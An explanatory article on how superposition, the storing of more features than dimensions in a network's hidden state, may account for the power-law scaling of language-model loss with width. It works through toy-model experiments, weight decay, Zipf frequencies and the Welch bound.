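# Superposition as an explanation of neural scaling laws

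## Scaling laws, features and the argument in outline

Neural scaling laws are empirical rules that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of data it trains on, or the length of its training. In language models, the error falls along a smooth curve called a power law as the models grow, and developers use this curve when deciding how large a model to train. Researchers have not agreed on why the curve has this shape. One possible explanation is based on superposition, in which a network's internal state stores more pieces of information than it has dimensions. Pieces stored this way interfere with one another, though less so as the network gets wider. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that this interference is a main source of the power law in language models.

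### Power laws and the loss of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero, but no model can achieve this because text is not fully predictable. For example, several words could reasonably follow "she walked into the", and nothing in the text determines which one does. The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain with infinite model size and infinite training, and any loss above that is reducible.

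Under a power law, the reducible loss is proportional to 1/x^a, where a is the exponent and x is the quantity that grows, such as the width of the network (a measure of size explained below). With an exponent of 1, doubling the width halves the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the width multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, which is a reduction of only about 7%, and halving it would take a network 1,024 times as wide. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose downward slope is the exponent.

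Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made such lines famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and found that loss fell as a power of parameter count, with an exponent of 0.076, so each doubling cut the loss by about 5%. Their formula had no irreducible term, although they noted that the curve would have to flatten eventually. The 0.076 therefore describes the whole loss and is not comparable with exponents that describe only the reducible part.

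The formula now in common use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses to

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team built on the strength of its results. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which should equal the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the shortfall of a model that has finished learning but has only N parameters to work with. B/D^b is the cost of stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample. (Hoffmann and colleagues write E, α and β for L₀, a and b; in work on superposition, E and α usually stand for other things.)

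Their fit gave a = 0.34, b = 0.28 and L₀ = 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted them again. The new fit gave a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, each with a standard error of about 0.02, and L₀ = 1.817. The results differed because the original team had averaged its fitting errors instead of summing them, which made the optimizer stop early, and had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably shifts the predictions when D is in the hundreds of billions. The exponent for model size, a, which a theory of superposition has to explain, barely changed.

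With the refitted values, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of about 1.974, of which 1.817 is irreducible, 0.075 comes from finite training and 0.082 comes from finite model size. The superposition account concerns only the small part due to model size, and how it shrinks as models get larger.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the Chinchilla formula arguably the most popular choice but show that the data constrain its parameters only loosely. On four published sets of training runs, they looked for parameter values that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The resulting estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, object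 that the formula simply adds separate terms for model size and training data. In their data, increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest, and the formula is off by several percent when one is large and the other small. An exponent from a Chinchilla fit is therefore more uncertain than its standard error suggests.

### Width, depth and the number of parameters

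Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token it reads. The length of this list is the width, m. Layers update the hidden state one after another, and the number of layers is the depth, ℓ. After the last layer, the language-model head, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

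Width and depth together fix most of the parameter count. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text and uses four matrices of m × m numbers. It also has a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately: one matrix expands the hidden state to 4m numbers and another brings it back to m, for a further 8m². As Kaplan and colleagues worked out, this gives

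N ≈ 12m²ℓ

if one leaves out the parameters that store the vocabulary. Chinchilla has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, so the rule gives 64 billion, close to its nominal 70 billion.

The rule matters here because superposition depends on a model's width m, while the Chinchilla formula measures model size only by the parameter count N. If width and depth both double, N rises eightfold, so a loss proportional to 1/m also appears proportional to 1/N^(1/3). An exponent of 1 in width can therefore correspond to an exponent near 0.33 in parameters, although the extra depth may also have lowered the loss. Comparing losses at a fixed N does little to separate the effects of width and depth. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

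### Features that share a space

The hidden state is a list of m numbers, so it is also a point in m-dimensional space. Much research on the internals of neural networks assumes that directions in this space represent properties of the input. The standard example comes from older work on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in this way. For example, one feature could be that the text is in French, and another that the current token refers to Martin Luther King.

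The word "feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of most of this vocabulary, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions without committing to any. They leaned towards counting as a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The geometry requires only that each feature has a vector and that the hidden state is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's vector.

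In a plane, two features can have vectors at right angles, so reading one picks up nothing from the other. If there are three features, with unit vectors spread evenly 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −1/2. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, though the last two should be 0. Interference is this error that an active feature causes in the readings of others because their vectors overlap. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, which makes interference unavoidable.

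Three vectors in a plane overlap heavily, but vectors in a high-dimensional space need not. A space of m dimensions can hold only m vectors at exact right angles, but, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network a few thousand dimensions wide could therefore in principle give an enormous number of features their own directions while keeping every pairwise overlap small.

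### Why the readout has to be nonlinear

Overlap between features helps only if a later step can discard the interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with two features in a single dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The model adds 1 to its one stored number if the first feature is present and subtracts 1 if the second is.

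A linear readout can only rescale that number and add a constant. At best it explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. In total, this is no more variance than the model would explain by storing one feature perfectly and discarding the other, so superposition has no advantage here.

A ReLU, a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, changes the outcome. Applying it to the stored number gives the first feature, and applying it to the number with its sign flipped gives the second. Both readings are correct unless the two features occur together, in which case they cancel and both appear absent. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a model that kept the first feature and always read the second as absent. For features present 1% of the time, that is 0.0002 compared with 0.01.

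The three vectors in the plane work the same way. When one feature is active, ReLU sets the other two readings of −1/2 to zero, and the active feature is recovered exactly. When two features are active at full strength, each reads as 1/2. When all three are active at full strength, their vectors sum to zero, so the hidden state is the same as for an input with no active features.

Elhage and colleagues give the general reason. In a linear model, representing a feature lowers the loss and each squared overlap between features raises it, and representing more than m features never gives a lower loss overall. ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active. A negative bias, meaning a constant subtracted before the ReLU, also removes small positive interference but shrinks the true readings somewhat. All of this depends on sparsity, since rare features are seldom active together.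 When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important if the features were nearly always present. With each feature absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

### Zipf's law

Features also differ in how common they are. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. This is a power law with an exponent of 1 that describes the text, not the model. Theories of scaling use the more general form p_i ∝ 1/i^α, where p_i is the frequency of the feature of rank i and α, the data exponent, sets how quickly frequencies fall. The frequencies matter because a model that ignores a feature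 incurs extra loss each time that feature appears. Features more abstract than words could follow a different curve.

### Four premises

The argument of Liu and colleagues breaks down into four premises.

1. A language model has far more features to represent than it has dimensions. Vocabularies alone exceed 50,000 tokens, against hidden states of at most a few thousand dimensions, and abstract concepts come on top of the tokens.

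2. The model represents nearly all of these features, and their vectors overlap as a result. Liu and colleagues call this strong superposition. The alternative is weak superposition, in which roughly the m most frequent features get clean directions and the model drops the rest. With six features and three dimensions, the extreme weak case gives the three most frequent features an axis each and loses the other three; the strong case fits six overlapping vectors into the same space. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied how a small model passes from partial to full representation as it widens.

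3. Interference, and the loss it causes, falls in proportion to one over the width. If unit vectors point evenly in all directions of an m-dimensional space, the square of the dot product of two of them averages 1/m, and the loss follows these squared overlaps. Doubling the width then halves this part of the loss.

4. This loss is a leading part of what larger models remove. A larger model is usually deeper as well as wider, and developers usually train it on more text. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, accordingly write the total loss as a sum of four parts, due to limited training time, limited width, limited depth and the unpredictability of the text.

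The first three premises imply a loss that shrinks as 1/m, but they could all be true even if that loss were too small to notice. The fourth premise is needed to connect it to the curves that Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues measured.

The third premise departs from most earlier work. In what Liu and Gore call the mainstream view, a model learns the most frequent or most important things first, and the loss follows a power law because the data does. Other theories derive the exponent from the geometry of the data. On all these accounts, a large enough change in the data changes the exponent. If interference is responsible for the scaling, the 1/m comes from the geometry of the hidden space and should hold across a wide range of feature frequencies, including some that don't follow a power law. Different data would then change the loss at a given width, but not how fast the loss falls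 as width increases.

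## The toy model, and the loss when superposition is weak

Testing whether the exponent comes from the data or from interference requires a network in which the two can be varied separately. Language models don't allow this, because nobody has a full list of their features or knows how often each one occurs. Liu and colleagues therefore adapted Elhage and colleagues' small network, which compresses a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and is trained to recover the list from them. The experimenter sets the number of features, how common each one is, and the network's width.

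In slides for NeurIPS 2025, Liu and colleagues compare the toy model's features to tokens and its inputs to sentences. A language model also compresses a long, mostly empty list of which tokens are present into a short, dense hidden state, then expands that into a long list of scores for the next token. The toy model keeps only this bottleneck, with no transformer layers or token prediction, so any loss left after full training comes from the hidden state being too small.

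### The inputs

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for every feature. The number for feature i is

x_i = u_i v_i

where u_i decides whether the feature is present and v_i how strongly. The switch u_i equals 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise. The strength v_i is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, so it averages 1. Its square averages 4/3, a number that returns in the formula for the loss. All these draws are independent, which is a simplification, because in real text some features tend to occur together.

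The numbering runs from the most frequent feature to the least. The p_i sum to the activation density E, the average number of features active in one input. If there are 1,000 features, E is 1 and frequencies follow Zipf's law, the most common feature appears in about 13% of inputs and the rarest in about one in 7,500.

Elhage and colleagues weighted features by importance, so errors on some features added more to the loss than errors on others. Here the loss weights all errors equally, so a common feature matters more than a rare one only because it appears more often.

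### Compression and readout

The network has two sets of adjustable numbers, a matrix W with n rows and m columns and a list b of n biases. It computes

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Row i of the matrix, W_i, is the vector of feature i. The first equation adds up the vectors of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, and so produces the hidden state h of m numbers. The second takes the dot product of h with every feature's vector, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Written out for a single feature, the output is

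y_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

where ‖W_i‖ is the length, or norm, of the feature's vector. The first term is the feature's own signal, which comes back at the right strength if the vector has length 1. The sum is the interference from all other active features.

If a row shrinks to zero, both the signal and the interference disappear. The output for that feature is then ReLU(b_i) for every input, so the model no longer represents the feature. Each row must therefore either be long enough to represent its feature, which causes interference with other features, or shrink to zero.

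The loss is the squared error summed over all features and averaged over inputs:

L = ⟨‖y − x‖²⟩

with the angle brackets standing for the average. Language models use a different loss, and they turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax instead of a ReLU with a bias. According to the slides by Liu and colleagues, this difference does not alter the scaling.

Liu and colleagues trained two sets of models. The smaller models had n = 1,000 features and widths m from 10 to 100. The larger ones had n = 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, a range of just over two powers of ten. This wider range makes it easier to tell a true power law from a curve that only looks straight over a short stretch. The widest model has about 10.5 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models. Each training step used new random inputs, so the models could not memorize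 a fixed dataset, and a shortage of data does not explain the remaining loss.

### Weight decay as a control

Unless the experimenter controls it, the degree of superposition in a network like this one depends on the data. Elhage and colleagues found that their small network stored two, then four, then five features in two dimensions as the features became rarer. If an experimenter changes the feature frequencies in such a network, the number of stored features also changes, and the experimenter cannot tell which change affected the loss.

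Liu and colleagues separated them with weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, regardless of the data. With learning rate η and decay strength γ, each step subtracts ηγW_i from row i, in addition to the usual correction that reduces the error.

Decay removes rare features first. Take a feature whose vector has length s and overlaps with no other. Its average squared error is (4/3)p_i(1 − s²)², because the output is s² times the true strength. Under plain gradient descent, the error pushes the vector to grow at a relative rate of (16/3)p_i(1 − s²), while decay shrinks it at the relative rate γ. The two balance at

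s² = 1 − 3γ/(16p_i)

If p_i is below 3γ/16, no positive length satisfies this equation, and the vector shrinks to zero. The vectors for common features therefore end up slightly too short, and those for rare features disappear. Commonly used optimizers rescale the gradient, which moves the cut-off, but a rare feature still produces a weaker push than a common one, while the decay is the same for both.

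For negative γ, Liu and colleagues used a different rule, which pulls each row towards length 1 by stretching shorter rows and shortening longer ones ("weight growth" in the slides). They chose this rule because multiplying a row by a number slightly above 1 at every step would make it grow without limit. It makes it hard for any row to vanish, so the model has to give every feature a vector. If n is much larger than m, these vectors must overlap, and training can only arrange them to minimise the harm from overlap.

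### Weak and strong superposition

To see which regime a trained model is in, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of features it represents by counting the rows of W longer than 1/2 and dividing by n. With 1,000 features and a width of 100, this share would be 0.1 for a model without superposition and 1 for a model that represents every feature.

A threshold of 1/2 does not seem arbitrary, because the lengths appear to cluster rather than spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the toy-model experiments of Guo and colleagues, which used equally frequent features, the lengths in narrow models formed two separate groups, one near zero and one of order 1. In wide models they formed a single group well away from zero.

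In the weak regime, where the model keeps roughly the m most frequent features, the share is close to m/n. In the strong regime it is close to 1. Intermediate models exist too, because the weight decay can take any value.

Features can still overlap in the weak superposition regime. A model with 100 dimensions that represents 120 of its 1,000 features is in superposition by definition, but most of its loss still comes from the 880 features it dropped. The mathematics is simplest in the ideal limit, where exactly m vectors are at right angles and every other row is zero.

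### What dropped features cost

In that limit the loss follows from a short calculation. A represented feature has a vector of length 1 and no overlaps, so the network recovers it exactly and it adds nothing to the loss. For a dropped feature, suppose that the output is always 0. When the feature is absent, this is correct. When it is present with strength v_i, the squared error is v_i², which averages 4/3. Since the feature is present with probability p_i, it contributes (4/3)p_i on average. If the model represents the K most frequent features, adding up the rest gives

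L ≈ (4/3) Σ_{i>K} p_i

The sum is the expected number of features that are active in an input but missing from the model. In the ideal case, K equals m, and the width only sets where the sum begins. The quantization theory, which explains scaling by the skills a model has not yet learned, leads to a similar sum.

Guo and colleagues show that the best constant output for a feature the model does not represent is the feature's average value, here p_i. Outputting p_i instead of 0 lowers the feature's contribution to the loss from (4/3)p_i to (4/3)p_i − p_i². The reduction is small for rare features. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and an activation density of 1, the most frequent feature dropped at a width of 10 appears in about 1.2% of inputs, and outputting its average would reduce its loss by less than 1%. Trained models usually don't achieve even this reduction. Guo and colleagues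 found that the biases of dropped features tend to end up negative, where the ReLU outputs zero and small changes in the bias have no effect, so there is no gradient to move them.

### From frequencies to an exponent

How fast the loss falls with width now depends on how much of the total frequency lies beyond rank m. For p_i ∝ 1/i^α, replacing the sum by an integral gives

Σ_{i>m} p_i ∝ (m^(1−α) − n^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

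If α is greater than 1 and n is much larger than m, the term with n is small, and the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α−1). The width exponent is therefore

α_m = α − 1

Doubling the width halves the loss when α = 2 and cuts it by about 29% when α = 1.5. The exponent is smaller than α because the loss adds up all the dropped features, not just the first. The feature of rank 2m is 2^α times rarer than the feature of rank m, but the tail starting at 2m is also spread over twice as many ranks.

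At α = 1 the integral gives a logarithm instead of a power. The dropped share of the total frequency is

ln(n/m) / ln n

For n = 1,000, this share is ln 100 / ln 1,000, or 2/3, at a width of 10, and ln 10 / ln 1,000, or 1/3, at a width of 100. Adding up the individual frequencies gives slightly lower shares, 0.61 and 0.31, because the integral behind the formula only roughly approximates the sum over the first few ranks. With an activation density of 1, the predicted losses are 4/3 of the summed shares, about 0.81 and 0.41, so making the model ten times wider only roughly halves the loss.

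This logarithmic curve has no fixed exponent. On logarithmic axes, its downward slope is 1/ln(n/m), which is about 0.22 at a width of 10 and twice that at 100. Zipf's law for word frequencies has an exponent of 1, so if words were the features of a language model in the weak regime, its loss on these axes would keep steepening with width.

When α is below 1, rare features account for so much of the total frequency that a narrow model captures little of it. The share it misses is approximately 1 − (m/n)^(1−α), which stays near 1 until the width m is a sizeable fraction of the number of features n.

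The table gives the shares of total frequency that the formula predicts for a model that represents exactly the m most frequent of 1,000 features. The last column is the exponent of the power law that would connect the two widths.

| How frequency falls with rank i | Dropped at m = 10 | Dropped at m = 100 | Average exponent between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i^0.5 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 1/i | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
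| 1/i^1.5 | 0.22 | 0.053 | 0.61 |
| 1/i² | 0.057 | 0.0054 | 1.02 |
| In a straight line, to almost zero at rank 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Exponentially, as e^(−i/50) | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

For α = 2 the average exponent is close to the predicted 1, but for α = 1.5 it is 0.61 instead of 0.5. The exponent is too high because the tail stops at rank 1,000, so its sum shrinks faster than it would with infinitely many features. This effect is strongest when α is only a little above 1. The rule α_m = α − 1 is exact only in the limit of very many features, so results from a small toy model should deviate from it somewhat.

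### How trained models compare

Liu and colleagues checked the formula for the loss before they turned to the exponent. They counted a feature as represented if its row in the trained weights was longer than 1/2, then compared the frequencies of the remaining features with the measured loss. The two agreed well in the weak regime. This supports the account of where the loss comes from without assuming that the model represents exactly m features.

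The exponent is a stricter test, because an exponent of α − 1 follows only if the number of represented features grows in proportion to the width. Weight decay doesn't guarantee this. Too much removes features the model had room for, leaving dimensions unused, and too little allows features to overlap. Liu and colleagues therefore selected nine cases close to the ideal of no superposition and plotted their measured exponents, α_m, against α. The points lay close to the line α_m = α − 1. The slides summarize the result as a power law in feature frequency producing a power law in loss.

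Because of this selection, the agreement confirms only that a model has the calculated loss if it keeps the m most frequent features and drops the others. Models trained with an arbitrary positive weight decay may not follow the same line.

Liu and colleagues also tried frequencies that do not follow a power law, and in the weak regime the loss then did not follow one either. This follows from the formula. If frequency falls in a straight line from the first rank to the last, the dropped share is about (1 − m/n)², which is nearly flat while m is much smaller than n. In the example with 1,000 features, the slope on logarithmic axes is about 0.02 at a width of 10 and about 0.22 at a width of 100. If frequency falls exponentially, the dropped share is also exponential, e^(−m/50) in the example, and the slope grows in proportion to the width, from 0.2 at a width of 10 to 2 at a width of 100.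 The averages in the table for these two cases don't describe any part of either curve particularly well.

So in the weak regime the power law has to come from the data, as the mainstream view would predict. One would still have to explain why the features of language have power-law frequencies, and why their exponent produces the measured loss. In the strong regime, by contrast, the loss exponents are near 1 for a wide range of feature frequencies.

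### Did the optimizer impose the result?

An obvious objection is that both regimes are artificial. Liu and colleagues pushed the models into weak or strong superposition with a term unrelated to recovering the input, rather than with reconstruction error alone. A different setting of that term would have produced a different scaling law from the same data.

The objection is largely correct for the weak regime, as a calculation by Guo and colleagues shows. They start from the ideal case, with m features at right angles, and give feature m + 1 the vector opposite to that of feature m. As in the earlier case of two features in one dimension, errors occur only when these two features are both active. The weaker one then disappears, and the model's output for the stronger one is too low by the weaker one's strength.

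With strengths between 0 and 2, the squared error in that event averages 4/3, so storing feature m + 1 adds an expected error of (4/3)p_m p_{m+1}. It also removes the error from dropping that feature, which is about (4/3)p_{m+1}. The added error is therefore roughly p_m times the error removed. If feature m appears in 1% of inputs, storing the extra feature adds about a hundredth as much error as it removes. A model that minimizes only the reconstruction error will therefore always store more than m features, provided that they are rare and independent. Independence matters because pairing two features that always occurred together would add at least as much error as it removed.

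The same holds when a model stores many extra features instead of one. Guo and colleagues show that the resulting increase in loss is then smaller than the reduction by a factor of the order of E/n, the probability that a given feature is active. This is consistent with their results from training models on 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 active on average and no weight decay. The number of represented features exceeded the width at every width they tried. The narrower models left some features out, so models can drop features without weight decay. But these models never reached the state without overlap that implies α_m = α − 1.

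Liu and colleagues set the degree of superposition directly so that they could compare models that had the same data and width but stored different numbers of features. They could then change the feature frequencies without also changing the regime. They found that if a model drops all but its most frequent features, the data determine how its loss scales. This holds whether weight decay, a linear readout or something else made the model drop the others.

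The toy model cannot show whether language models are in weak or strong superposition. In their slides, Liu and colleagues say they did not study in detail why language models would be in strong superposition, though they suspect that sparse features and the error correction of softmax both favor it. They also say that their work relies on observing and analyzing the toy model, without a rigorous solution. This matters little in the weak regime, where the loss is a sum that is easy to check. In the strong regime, the loss depends on how thousands of overlapping vectors are arranged, and no comparably simple sum describes it.

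## Strong superposition: why the loss falls as one over width

Under strong superposition the model drops no features, so the loss comes from interference. Liu and colleagues explained how this loss falls with width using general facts about vectors in m dimensions, and compared these facts with trained models. The facts about average overlap are theorems, but the step from overlap to loss is partly an approximation. The results for very uneven feature frequencies are so far only observations.

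### From overlap to squared error

Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that only feature j is active, with strength v. Before the bias and the ReLU, the interference in the readout of any other feature i is then v(W_i · W_j), and the squared error is v²(W_i · W_j)². At strength 1, an overlap W_i · W_j of 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.01, and halving the overlap cuts the error to a quarter. We therefore need to know how the squared overlap changes with width.

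In the experiments, the number of active features varies between inputs. Liu and colleagues still expected the single-feature case to give the right exponent, because the exponent did not depend on the activation density. In models with 1,000 features and Zipf frequencies, they raised the activation density E from 1 to about 7.5, at which point the most common feature appears in every input. The loss grew roughly in proportion to E, while the exponent under strong superposition stayed near 1.

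### Overlaps between random vectors

If two unit vectors in m dimensions have independent random directions, their mean squared overlap is exactly 1/m. Rotation doesn't change dot products, so we can rotate the axes until one vector lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the other vector. That vector has length 1, so the squares of its m coordinates add up to 1. Every direction is equally likely, so the squares all have the same average, which must be 1/m.

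The spread around this mean follows from the average fourth power of a coordinate, which is 3/(m(m + 2)). Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance of the squared overlap:

2(m − 1) / (m²(m + 2))

For large m, the variance is about 2/m², so the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the mean. Some pairs of random vectors therefore overlap much more than others.

At a width of 1,000, the mean squared overlap is 0.001. A typical overlap is the square root of this, about 0.032, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Fewer than one pair in 600 overlaps by more than 0.1. Doubling the width to 2,000 halves the mean squared overlap but reduces the typical overlap only to 0.022.

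This decline is compatible with the exponential growth in the number of nearly perpendicular directions as m increases, as Liu and colleagues explain in their slides. Among n random vectors, the largest squared overlap is on the order of ln(n)/m. The number of vectors can therefore grow exponentially with the width if the largest tolerated overlap is fixed, but for a fixed number of vectors, the squared overlap shrinks only as 1/m. The second case applies to scaling laws, because the text contains the same features however wide the model is.

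### The Welch bound

A short proof shows that, when n is much larger than m, training cannot find an arrangement with a much lower average squared overlap than random directions have.

Write the dot products of all n unit vectors into an n × n matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the matrix add up to n. At most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero, because the vectors lie in an m-dimensional space. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. For m numbers with a sum of n, the sum of squares is smallest when each number equals n/m, which gives n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal leaves

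mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is a form of the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. The three vectors spread evenly in a plane meet it exactly, because each pair has an overlap of −1/2, whose square, 1/4, equals the right-hand side. The largest squared overlap can't be below the average, so the largest overlap in absolute value is at least κ, the square root of the right-hand side.

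The bound is almost exactly 1/m − 1/n. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, 1/n is negligible and the bound approaches 1/m, the value for random vectors. With 1,000 features, the bound is 0.099 at a width of 10 and 0.0090 at a width of 100, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 for random vectors. A good arrangement can do much better on average only when the width is a sizeable fraction of the number of features. At a width of 500, for example, the bound is half the random value.

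A trained model can have a mean squared overlap close to 1/m without having learned a special geometry. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) generated seven sets of random vectors, with between 4.5 and 85 times as many vectors as dimensions. With the best possible linear readout, the average interference in each set was within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum. This helps the explanation of the scaling law, because the 1/m average does not depend on training finding a rare configuration.

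### Equiangular tight frames

A set of unit vectors meets the bound on the average exactly when the m eigenvalues are all equal. Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame. It covers all directions of the space evenly, and one exists for every n ≥ m. In an equiangular tight frame, every pair of vectors also has an overlap of the same size, though the signs may differ. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that equiangular tight frames are the only sets whose largest overlap equals κ.

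An equiangular tight frame in real m-dimensional space can contain at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors, a limit known as Gerzon's bound. The three vectors in the plane reach it, and so does a set of 276 vectors in 23 dimensions, in which every overlap is either 1/5 or −1/5. In several other dimensions no set reaches the limit, according to *Grassmannian packings* (2022).

Passing this limit hardly changes how small the largest overlap can be. At m(m + 1)/2 vectors, the Welch bound on the largest squared overlap is 1/(m + 2). *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* (2017) gives a bound of 1/m for any larger set. The average squared overlap can also stay at its minimum, because the limit applies only to making all overlaps equal, and tight frames have no upper limit on size.

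### What the ReLU and the bias remove

A squared overlap of 1/m is small, but one active feature disturbs the readouts of all n − 1 others. With a linear readout and no bias, the squared errors would add up to at least v²(n − m)/m, or roughly n/m times the squared strength. Outputting zero for everything would give a smaller error of v². The mean squared overlap therefore explains a loss of 1/m only if the readout also removes most of the interference.

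The 276 vectors in 23 dimensions show how this can work. Suppose one feature is active, with a strength v between 0 and 2. A linear readout has an average squared error of 14.7, because the interference adds up to 11v², whereas outputting zero for every feature gives 1.33. Adding a bias of −0.4 to every feature's readout and then applying the ReLU reduces the error to 0.14. The interference in an inactive feature's readout is at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so all the inactive features correctly come out as zero. The active feature comes out 0.4 too low, or as zero if its strength is below 0.4.

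Slightly longer vectors reduce the error further by compensating for the bias. If the vectors have length 1.17 and the bias grows in proportion to the squared length, the inactive features still read as zero, but the active one is closer to its true strength on average, and the error falls to 0.043. For any equiangular tight frame, the same calculation gives an error of about κ² when κ is small, and so about 1/m when n is much larger than m. The error then barely depends on the number of features, because the ReLU removes all the interference and leaves only the distortion of the active feature.

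This calculation proves that a loss of about 1/m is achievable with one active feature and a suitable set of vectors, but not that no better arrangement exists or that training finds this one. Liu and colleagues argue less formally that the best biases should be small, negative and similar in magnitude to the overlaps. The error in the active feature's own reading is then also of order 1/√m, so its square is of order 1/m.

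When several features are active, their interference can add up in one readout and exceed the bias. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) analyzed this case for many equally frequent features, using a variant of the network with separate compression and readout matrices. They treated the total interference in each readout as Gaussian noise. This noise depends on the overlaps only through their sum and the sum of their squares, and a relative of the Welch bound sets its minimum variance. Guo and colleagues use a formula in which the variance is 4/3 times the number of active features times the Welch bound, so ten active features at a width of 1,000 give a standard deviation of about 0.12.

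A bias a few standard deviations below zero suppresses most of this noise. Both the bias and the noise shrink as 1/√m, so the squared error again shrinks as 1/m. Guo and colleagues later derived this decay for large models in which every feature is represented. They note that the Gaussian approximation overestimates how much interference gets through the ReLU.

Two results from Cowsik and colleagues support this account. They built a weight matrix by hand, with uniform statistics and the lowest possible noise, and it gave essentially the same loss as trained models. The exact positions of the vectors therefore seem to matter little when all features are equally frequent. They also showed that for very sparse inputs, replacing the ReLU with any other function applied to each output separately can improve the loss by at most a constant factor, which would lower the loss curve without making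 it steeper.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a related result without the Gaussian assumption, for features that are either absent or present at strength 1. If the vectors nearly form a tight frame and have small overlaps, a ReLU with a suitable bias recovers exactly which features are active, with high probability. This holds as long as the average number of active features is at most on the order of m/ln(n). The theorem supports the explanation of the ReLU and bias, but it does not establish the loss exponent because it only concerns which features are present.

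### The exponents of trained models

Liu and colleagues tested the 1/m prediction on the larger toy models, with 10,240 features, using the rule that pulls each row towards length 1. The activation density was 1, and the frequencies fell with rank in three different ways.

| How frequency falls with rank i | Fitted width exponent, α_m | Widths in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, as e^(−i/400) | 1.01 ± 0.05 | 8 to 1,024 |
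| As a power law, 1/i^1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 32 to 1,024 |
| In a straight line, as n − i | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 32 to 1,024 |

All three losses were close to power laws, with exponents near 1. For the power-law frequencies, the weak-superposition rule α_m = α − 1 would predict an exponent of 0.2. These results are the main evidence that strong superposition makes the exponent largely independent of the data. The losses were also lower than those of weakly superposed models of the same width.

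The fits for the power-law and straight-line frequencies leave out the two narrowest models, because their points did not lie on the straight part of the curve. The exponent for straight-line frequencies is about two standard errors below 1. The limited number of features does not explain that difference, because at a width of 1,024 the Welch bound is about 10% below 1/m, which would make the loss fall slightly faster than 1/m, not more slowly.

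The smaller models covered 17 values of α between 0 and 2. The geometric argument is best justified at α = 0, where all features are equally frequent, but the models' exponents stayed close to 1 over a wide range of α and rose only when the feature frequencies fell steeply.

### How the trained vectors are arranged

Trained vectors fell into two groups by length, even though the training rule favored length 1. Frequent features had vectors slightly longer than 1 and rare features had vectors slightly shorter, with few in between. Liu and colleagues call a feature strongly represented if its vector is longer than 1 and weakly represented if it is shorter. Both kinds occur within the strong superposition regime.

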